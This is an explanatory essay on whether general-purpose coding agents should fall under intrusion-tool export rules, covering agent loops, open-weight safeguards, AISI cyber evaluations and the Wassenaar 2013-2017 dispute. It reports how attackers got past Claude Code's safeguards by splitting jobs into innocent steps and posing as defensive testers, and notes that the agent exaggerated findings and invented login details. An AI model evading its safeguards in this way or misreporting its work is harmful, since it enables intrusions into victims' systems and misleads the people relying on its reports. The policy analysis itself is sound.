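# Should general-purpose coding agents be regulated as intrusion tools?

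## What a coding agent is and what counts as a hacking tool

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and tests code over many steps with little human direction. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs, add features and clean up old code. This work overlaps with an attacker's, because breaking into a computer often starts with looking for mistakes in the software it runs. Export lawyers use the term "dual-use" for products that have both legitimate civilian uses and military or harmful ones.

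States already have rules for hacking tools, including export lists and criminal offences for people who make or supply them. Those rules developed around products made solely to get into computers. Whether they suit a coding agent became a practical question on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of them. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, called the step unprecedented. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). One of the two models, Claude Fable 5, was general-purpose, meaning that Anthropic built it for a wide range of tasks rather than a single use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government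 directive to suspend access* (2026) put the model's users in the hundreds of millions.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent has two parts. One is a large language model, which is trained on text and code and produces text in reply to text. The other is an ordinary program around the model, often called a harness, which gives it tools to open, search and edit files and to run commands. Coding agents include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Devin, all of which appear as examples in *The End of Code Review* (2026).

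The two parts work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, and a single instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent told to fix failing tests may run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

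The harness can be very small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes a working agent built for teaching in 1,471 lines of Python, 18 of which are the loop. It gives the model five actions: list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish by handing over a patch. With a small commercial model from OpenAI, the agent solved eight of ten maintenance tasks. Earlier in the project, Valente had tried two freely downloadable models on a local machine and found them generally unsatisfactory. This was not a controlled comparison, but together with the low line count it suggests that most of the skill is in the model. A rule aimed at the harness would therefore regulate something a competent student could rewrite in a few weeks. Regulating the model would cover the source of most of the skill, but also everything the model does for people who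 never write code.

A coding agent differs from a chatbot that suggests code because the agent acts. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) notes that its actions run with privileges the user has delegated, so it can change files, processes and settings on a live system. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command its user could type, though the user can make it ask before it edits a file or runs a command. An agent runs commands the same way whether they serve a repair or a break-in. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

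### Remote access and open weights

Control over an agent depends heavily on where its model runs. A model consists of a design and its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Under remote access, the weights stay on the servers of the provider (the company that offers the agent or its model), and the user's machine exchanges text with those servers over the internet. The provider can log that traffic, refuse requests, close accounts and, as Anthropic did in June 2026, switch a model off for everyone in a day.

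An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Switching a coding agent to such a model can be easy. Bolin notes that Codex lets users choose which server it calls, provided that the server supports the same interface. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. After release, the developer no longer sees who uses the model or for what, and cannot trace a given misuse to its source.

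Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that aim to stop it from helping with harmful requests. Filters and monitoring run on the provider's servers, so they are not included with the weights. The weights do retain the safety training, but a user can undo it with further training, and Tse and colleagues point out that one person can then share the modified copy with many others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the safeguards of open-weight models as relatively easy to remove.

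Tse and colleagues do not oppose open release. One of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, is a Chinese developer that publishes open models itself. Among the benefits they list is that defenders can run a model on their own machines to look for flaws, without depending on a few closed providers. They add that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so the added risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-funded attackers.

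### Vulnerabilities, exploits and permission

Much of the legal argument depends on how security specialists distinguish vulnerabilities, exploits and malware. CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated the handling of software flaws for decades, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a written or unwritten security policy (*Vulnerability*). In practice it is usually a software flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, which may be only to demonstrate that the vulnerability exists, according to CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents*. Malware is software that adversaries use to compromise a system, and only some of it contains exploits.

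The word "exploit" covers code that harms nobody, and much legitimate work involves writing such code. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, describes testers as "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The owner's permission makes the work lawful, and nothing in the tool shows whether permission was given. *Penetration testing*, a British government guide, therefore calls for public-service teams to establish before a test whether a supplier has agreed to let them look at its systems.

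As CERT/CC observes, people can discover software flaws by deliberately hunting for them or by noticing something odd as users. The finder usually follows coordinated disclosure, reporting the flaw privately to the software's maker, who prepares a fix before the public learns of both. Some reports include proof-of-concept code, a working example of how to attack the flaw. People in the field have never agreed on how much to publish or when, according to CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Some practice what CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* calls limited disclosure, holding back the proof of concept until a fix is out to slow down attackers. They already treat a small piece of test code as sensitive, but only temporarily, because it is close to harmless once most users have installed the fix.

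### Spyware, Metasploit and the compiler

In everyday speech, an intrusion tool is any program people use to get into a computer system without permission, or to test whether that is possible, so the term covers very different products.

Commercial spyware is the clearest case of a hacking tool. A US executive order of March 2023 restricted the government's own use of it. The order's definition covers an "end-to-end software suite" that lets its user gain remote access to a computer without the consent of the computer's user, administrator or owner (quoted in MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology). Access without consent is part of the product's purpose, so a rule can identify it by its function. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a UK intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion capabilities, which include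 spyware, knowledge of vulnerabilities and hackers for hire.

Unlike a general-purpose coding agent, Metasploit comes with exploits. Rapid7, the security company that maintains it, describes it in *Getting Started with Metasploit* as an open-source penetration-testing platform that gives users current exploit code for many systems and lets them write their own. New modules come out weekly. One listed on 30 October 2026 lets anyone who already has a login take full control through Portainer, a program for managing packaged software, whether that person is a tester with a contract or a thief with a stolen password. Still, a regulator could describe Metasploit by the exploits it contains.

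Hardly anyone considers compilers or debuggers hacking tools, and neither contains attack code. A compiler translates a programmer's code into a program the machine can run, and a debugger lets the programmer pause a running program and inspect its memory. An attacker may well need both, especially the debugger, which can show what a crash has damaged.

*Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay from the AI security company Irregular, argues that debugging and code-analysis tools serve both attack and defence, and that only the operator's intention decides whether using Metasploit or Wireshark, a program that records network traffic, has a good or bad result. That is a fair remark about outcomes, but as a guide to regulation it overlooks differences in how tools are designed. Intention matters for both Metasploit and a compiler, but only Metasploit comes with a library of working code for breaking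 into systems, and spyware is designed to disregard consent.

A coding agent is like a compiler in its market and the purpose its makers give it, and Valente makes the same comparison when explaining how quickly agents have become part of software work. In what it can produce, it is closer to Metasploit, because it can write an exploit on request and run it, even though it comes with no catalogue of exploits. As sold, it is not spyware, but a determined user can build something like an intrusion system around it.

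A coding agent differs from a compiler in that it can contribute ideas to an attack. Someone who compiles an exploit has already found the flaw and worked out how to use it. An agent can do some of that work, and can choose what to try next when an attempt fails, so it resembles a hired programmer more than it resembles the other tools. This is awkward for lawyers because a court can examine the state of mind of a programmer who helps with a burglary and send them to prison, but it can't do the same with an agent. How much the difference from a compiler should matter depends on how much of the attacker's work the agent does, which has to be measured.

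Another difference supports the opposite conclusion. A compiler's maker doesn't know what people compile, but the provider of a remotely accessed agent can monitor its use and refuse requests. The law can therefore regulate a party that has no equivalent for compilers.

### The file reader

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small program that opens image files. Users complain that it crashes on some images, so the maintainer asks a coding agent to find and fix the cause.

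The agent reads the code and writes a short script that feeds damaged files to the program until it crashes. Writing such scripts is routine. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a comparison of lightweight coding agents, includes a repair agent that runs reproduction scripts written by the model. The agent examining the picture program then traces the crash to a memory error. Each picture file begins with a number that gives the length of the data after it. The program sets aside a fixed amount of memory and copies in as much data as that number indicates, without checking that it will fit. If the number is too large, the program writes past the end of that memory and over whatever is stored next to it. Programmers call this a buffer overflow.

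The patch is a single check that rejects the file if the data will not fit. The agent also adds a test with an oversized file that crashes the old version of the program and that the new version rejects. Any experienced reviewer would approve both the patch and the test, which stays with the program to catch any later change that brings the fault back.

Under CERT/CC's definition, that test is an exploit, since it uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect, here a crash. An attacker would also begin with it, because it shows that a file from a stranger can overwrite the program's memory, and where. The attacker still has to learn what lies beyond the overrun space, choose data that makes the program follow the attacker's instructions instead of crashing, bypass the defences of modern operating systems, and get a victim to open the file. Those steps can be hard, and many crashes never lead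 to anything worse.

A stranger who has downloaded the program's public source code could make the same request, word for word, and get the same patch and test. Neither the stranger nor the maintainer has broken into anything, because the agent worked on a copy that its user was entitled to run. If the maintainer publishes the patch and the test together, every user who has not yet updated is exposed to attack by anyone who reads them. If the stranger discards the patch and keeps the test, the test becomes the first step of an attack, even though the agent did the same work.

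A provider that sees only the request has little evidence of the user's intent. Irregular points out that people can lie about their purpose or split a harmful job into innocent-looking steps. By Anthropic's account, the evidence behind the June 2026 order was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block, and it consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had a great deal at stake in the dispute, but the request it describes is very nearly the same as the maintainer's.

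### Two families of rule

Two kinds of rules might apply to the file reader. The first kind restricts who may have a tool, and includes export lists, emergency export orders, government licensing and a provider's own vetting of customers. These rules operate before anyone runs the agent, so officials or providers have to identify the dangerous product or customer in advance. For the file reader, such a rule might depend on whether the maintainer lives abroad, and it would apply in the same way whether the maintainer meant to publish the patch or sell the test.

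Other rules determine who pays for harm. If someone uses the test to build a real attack and a victim loses money, courts can decide whether the intruder alone must pay or whether those who helped, including the company that made the agent, must pay too. These rules don't affect the maintainer's ordinary repair. They are hard to apply because the victim has to prove that the break-in is connected to a particular agent, and then to something its maker did wrong.

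Criminal offences of making or supplying hacking tools forbid supply, as a restriction does, but they often depend on what the supplier intended or knew, which is closer to how courts assign blame. Open weights make it harder both to restrict supply and to assign blame. A restriction can only take effect before the weights are released, and after a break-in there may be no provider's log to connect the attack to the model.

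## How much coding agents help an attacker, and how long the lead lasts

The more of an attacker's work a coding agent can do, the stronger the case for restricting it. That case is weaker if attackers can soon get an equally good agent elsewhere. Researchers have measured both factors, mostly in laboratories. There is less evidence from real attacks, and much of it comes from companies that sell the agents or the defences.

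### The 2025 espionage campaign and other misuse

The central case is the espionage campaign of November 2025, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got past Claude Code's safeguards by splitting the job into innocent-looking steps and posing as a security firm running defensive tests. They also built their own software around the agent. People chose the targets and approved a handful of major steps, while the agent scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. According to Just Security, 80 to 90% of the operation was automated. The attackers got into only a few of their roughly thirty targets.

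Several security researchers doubted this account when it came out. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders would need to check it, and the attackers had relied largely on common open-source tools. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details. The 80 to 90% figure is the company's own estimate of how much of the work the agent did, and the rest may include most of the decisions that need experience.

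Still, attackers are often short of labour. Just Security cites Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who found that Russian cyber operations against Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion as prepared resources ran out. An agent that does the routine nine-tenths of the work would let the same operators sustain their attacks for longer and against more targets.

Other reports describe a wider range of users. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a US House subcommittee in June that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used agents at every stage of an attack, and that criminals with little skill were making money from ransomware that AI had written for them. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. His examples come mostly from 2025 threat reports. The July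 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, differs from these cases because OpenAI's own agents carried it out during a test.

### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it gave only to selected organisations. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

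The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview in two ways. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it starts inside a simulated company network and has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives a success rate of 73% on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

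Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial equipment. Within weeks, a newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

These ranges are easier to attack than real networks. They had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with network access, which a real attacker must first gain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems when given network access.

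Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead.

Most of these benchmarks test exploitation. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to write an exploit for each, and it scores points on a scale of 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running arbitrary code. The agent's oversized file only crashed the image program. ExploitBench measures the work of turning a crash like that into a usable attack, which is where Epoch AI found the clear jump.

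The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark hard enough to measure this gain, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

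Meserole told Congress that there had been no sudden jump. His main example was SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Researchers had forecast a score of 87% for early 2026, and Mythos Preview reached 93%. He also listed earlier discoveries, including about twenty unknown flaws that Google's Big Sleep agent had found by the summer of 2025. His examples concern repairing code and finding flaws, where Epoch AI did not find a clear jump either, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Together they suggest that a model's repair scores can stay close to forecast while its exploit-writing runs well ahead, so regulators who rely on ordinary coding benchmarks could miss the change.

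### The newest models

AISI also estimates the longest security task, measured by the time a human would need, that a model can finish with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

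By December AISI needed a harder range. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

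Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out three limits to the result. OpenAI's models ran with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Someone using the public version would face both the safeguards and the target's defenders.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* helps show how much the missing defenders might matter. On individual tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85%. On evasion, or staying undetected, they scored 52% and 51%. Evasion therefore improved least, and a range without defenders hardly tests it. GPT-6 Astra also failed against fully hardened targets. The public benchmarks for exploitation are becoming too easy to measure further progress. GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's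 *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

### Novices and experts

No human takes part in the range tests, so they measure what an agent can do alone. They don't show who gains most from having an agent, which Meserole described as an unsettled question.

Coding agents help experts mainly by letting them work at a larger scale. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 found that results depended on skilled people who could direct the model and check its output. John Hopper of SpecterOps told the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop that his company tracks how long an agent works before it fails or drifts off task, because that determines how many agents one operator can run at once (*Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*).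 Members of the 2025 espionage group likewise could already build attack software, and the agent let them do more in the same time.

Novices, by contrast, gain abilities they never had. The ransomware sellers in Meserole's testimony are the clearest real example. The Zero Energy result suggests that agents could help novices even more, since the user of an agent that takes over a network unaided has to supply little more than a target. But novices still have to gain initial access, avoid detection and collect the money without being traced by the police. They are also less able than state-backed teams to work around a provider's refusals. Restrictions on supply should therefore hold novices back more than experts, for as long as every good agent is behind a company's safeguards.

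### How far behind the open-weight models are

Most leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so a restriction on an American provider would not apply to them. AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by how old a closed model is when an open-weight model matches it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model at the time was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short security tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI considers the range figure weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

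Two newer estimates broadly agree. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Mythos 5 is one of the two models under the June export order. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

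*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models had the same tools, ran in the same kind of agent and had no internet connection. AISI turned off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released. One range, Doing Life, copies a small company network with live antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts each are too few to rank the models or to rule out a real difference between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in the tests.

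Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing hacking material from its training data. This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. The new model was still far more capable at hacking, probably because much of what an attacker needs comes with general skill at code.

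### What a restriction on one provider can buy

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. The gap also limits what a restriction on a single company can achieve. If a government cuts attackers off from one company's model on the day of its release, they lose that level of help only until they can use an equally able model from someone else, either a rival company whose safeguards they can get past or a developer that publishes its model's weights. If the order comes two months after release, the delay is two months shorter.

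Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Even a ban that kept every attacker away from Mythos 5 from its first day would have withheld that level of ability at the ranges for about five months. The delay would have been shorter if GPT-5.6 Sol or another closed model was as good and a determined attacker could jailbreak it. The reports that prompted the June order were even weaker grounds for restricting access, since CyberScoop notes that they described abilities already available in older, open-source and Chinese models.

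In July, people without access to the closed models were still missing a great deal, so *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), published soon after the June order, overstated the case for that summer. The British and American testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, that month. It reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reported that on ExploitBench it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models averaged 20. By November, lacking access to the closed models was much less of a disadvantage.

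A short lag can still matter if the gap in ability is large. If the length of security tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the leading closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. This calculation is rough because it combines two AISI estimates made with different methods. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 finished Zero Energy, which the newest OpenAI models solved every time.

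The restriction may also change the cap. Meserole warned the subcommittee about adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The copy gains abilities without the safeguards. If open-weight developers depend heavily on this, cutting off their access to a leading model would slow them down and widen the gap. It is unclear how much of the recent catching up comes from distillation, so a government could not rely on this effect.

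Cost is a weak barrier to attackers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, so few people could run it at home. But an attacker can rent such a model from a host, and Faisal puts the price of a successful run in the December test at about $42.

### Who has gained so far

The value of protecting the lead depends on how defenders use it. Security teams use agents mostly to search their own code. Cato Networks, a network security company, told CyberScoop that it uses OpenAI's models to find bugs its staff missed and decide which to patch first. According to Epoch AI, Palo Alto Networks, another security company, said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

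Writing exploits is part of this defensive work. Palo Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare both noted that Mythos Preview could chain several minor bugs into one serious attack, and this showed them which minor bugs to fix. Epoch AI also credits the model's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill with exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A rule that removed this skill from coding agents would leave defenders with longer lists of suspected flaws and less idea of which ones mattered.

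Evidence on real-world attacks is mixed. A month after the launch of Mythos Preview, security professionals thought that fears of a surge in attacks were overstated, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). In July, Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a threat-sharing group, told CyberScoop that its members saw attackers using AI to work "faster and at a slightly bigger scale", but not the predicted surge. Will Loucks of the White House cyber office said that attackers were exploiting known flaws sooner and taking over networks more quickly once inside. He also pointed to a sharp rise in the number of known flaws, but that number also rises when defenders search harder, so it doesn't measure attacks.

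All of these judgements predate the Zero Energy results. In December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the advance was a step change that alters the risks for every organisation. It based that on what models can now do, and a count of successful break-ins might lead to a different conclusion.

Defenders' gains are also uneven. A large company can find a flaw, patch it and install the patch within days, but small utilities, hospitals and volunteer maintainers often can't. Meserole expects attackers to turn to these targets as automation makes them worth the effort. AI can also add to maintainers' work. Just Security recounts that the curl project stopped paying for bug reports after a flood of poor ones written with AI.

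Restrictions also hinder defenders. The leading models often refuse many defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and OpenAI responded in August with a more permissive version for vetted users. Daniel told CyberScoop that, with open-weight and foreign models only months behind, the burden on law-abiding defenders might not be worth the "small hiccup" for adversaries. His argument is strongest for ordinary bug-hunting, which older and open-weight models already do well. It is weaker for the newest exploit-writing models, because a few months' head start would let the owners of widely used software fix many flaws before attackers had the same help.

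## The dispute over export controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2017

In December 2013 a group of states agreed to put export controls on products that break into computers. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, but the text could also be read to cover much ordinary security work. The argument over the wording lasted four years and is the closest precedent for regulating a coding agent through export law.

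After the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, reporters and campaigners found that several governments in the region had bought surveillance products from Western companies. *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), by the British campaign group Privacy International, reports that the French company Amesys had supplied Muammar Gaddafi's Libya with a system for monitoring internet traffic. It also reports that in Bahrain, someone had allegedly used the commercial spyware FinFisher against 77 computers, including those of human rights lawyers and politicians. Critics blamed France and Britain in particular for allowing such exports, and each country eventually proposed a new control, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015). The French proposal covered network monitoring and the British one covered spyware.

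They took these proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on which arms and dual-use goods to put under export control. It had 41 member states at the time. Members can change its lists only by consensus, and a change takes legal effect in a state only when that state writes it into its own law. Under an export control, the seller has to apply for a licence, which officials can grant or refuse. The French entry was so narrow that US officials expected it to cover only five or six systems, so nearly all the dispute was about the British one.

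### The 2013 definition

The British entry depends on a two-part definition of "intrusion software", and a program must meet both parts. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson sets out the definition's text and compares it with products on the market.

The first part requires the software to be "specially designed or modified" either to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". The text gives three examples of countermeasures. Data execution prevention stops a program from running code stored in memory meant for data. Address space layout randomisation shuffles the locations of code and data in memory so that an attacker can't predict them. Sandboxing confines a program so that it can't reach the rest of the system.

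The second part of the definition requires that the software, once past those defences, either extract or change data, or alter a program's standard path of execution so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, tools for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), copy-protection software, and tracking software that owners install on their own devices.

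The oversized picture file from the earlier example falls outside this definition. It crashes the old version of the program, but it does not hide from antivirus software or defeat any countermeasure. An exploit developed from it that got around the randomised memory layout and made the program run the attacker's code would be intrusion software. The words "specially designed" also narrow the definition. Anderson explains that this export law term refers to properties peculiarly responsible for meeting the description, so a product does not qualify merely because someone uses it in an intrusion.

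The definition is based on how spyware works, not on the harm software can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs dual-use export controls in the US Commerce Department, later said that the definition would not cover malware designed only to damage or destroy systems. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, add that many flaws are plain logic errors, which attackers can exploit without supplying any outside instructions.

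### Controlling the tools and the know-how

The members listed two main groups of items related to intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. The first is systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, or to communicate with it. The second is "technology" for developing intrusion software. In export law, "technology" means technical data and technical assistance.

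FinFisher is an example of how this was meant to work. FinSpy, the program that hides on the victim's phone or computer, is intrusion software, which the entry does not control. By Anderson's reading, an exporter does need a licence for the server that FinSpy reports to, the console an officer uses to operate it, and the products that install it on a device. A government that buys spyware needs all of these.

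In correspondence with Privacy International, British officials explained why the entry does not control intrusion software itself. If it did, researchers would need licences to send each other malware samples, and anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might need one too. General exemptions in the Wassenaar lists narrow the entry further by excluding software that is generally available to the public, technology in the public domain, and basic scientific research. Anderson puts Metasploit outside the control under these exemptions, although it exists to deliver exploits.

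The design suits a product that a company sells as a complete system much better than it suits research. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security…*, point out that researchers make progress by automating their work, and that they need to exchange finished samples, which the drafters left uncontrolled, as well as the methods and tools for producing exploits, which the drafters controlled.

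### The American proposal of May 2015

EU member states applied the new entry from the start of 2015. The United States took longer, and on 20 May 2015 BIS published a draft rule for comment in the Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015).

Under the draft, exporters would have needed a licence to export to any country except Canada. Almost none of the usual exceptions would have applied, apart from some exports to or for the US government. BIS said it would look favourably on applications to supply American companies and their subsidiaries outside certain countries of concern, business partners in a group of friendly countries, and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would have judged the rest case by case, taking human rights into account. Applicants would have had to describe what their product did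 and provide the relevant source code if BIS asked.

BIS also said it would normally refuse a licence for any product that contained or supported a rootkit or a zero-day exploit. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. *Pardon the “Intrusion”*, a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the draft defined neither term.

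The draft went beyond the agreed text. It mentioned rootkits and zero-day exploits, which the Wassenaar entry does not. BIS said the controlled systems include penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find vulnerabilities, and that controlled technology includes "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". BIS also withdrew the exception for mass-market software, which American law uses to implement the Wassenaar exemption for publicly available programs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, wrote that Wassenaar did not require these additions and that other members had not made them (EFF (2015)).

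BIS did not expect a large effect. It believed that it already controlled most of the products because they contained encryption, and planned to issue broad licences to make up for the lost exceptions. It also said in the notice that it did not know what the impact would be, and asked companies how many more applications they would have to file.

### Do attack and defence use the same techniques?

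Before BIS published anything, Bratus and colleagues had made the most general objection, arguing that the definition treats common programming techniques as signs of an attack. Their main example is Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a program's normal path of execution so that engineers can patch, monitor or debug it. They also cite BlackIce, an early personal firewall for Windows that installed itself by changing how the operating system ran.

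These examples are weaker than they look because altering the path of execution meets only one part of the definition. The software must also be specially designed to evade monitoring or defeat countermeasures, and Anderson therefore places BlackIce and antivirus products outside the definition. The examples rely on a wide reading, as does Ruohonen and Kimppa's suggestion that the second part might cover antivirus programs and firewalls because these extract data.

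Bratus gave better examples in his July 2015 comments to BIS (Bratus, 2015). One was the malware sandbox, a sealed environment in which analysts run captured malware and watch what it does. Sandboxes are specially designed to communicate with intrusion software, and the entry controlled products designed to do that. Many antivirus products contain sandboxes, yet BIS had said in its published FAQ that it knew of no defensive products, besides penetration-testing products, that the rule would catch.

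Tools for automatic exploit generation are an even harder case. They search a program for flaws and write a working exploit for each, which shows the program's owner that the flaw is real and that existing defences don't stop the exploit. The controls covered these tools under any reading of "generation", unless they were publicly available. Coding agents now do this work for security teams, who value the exploits for the same reason.

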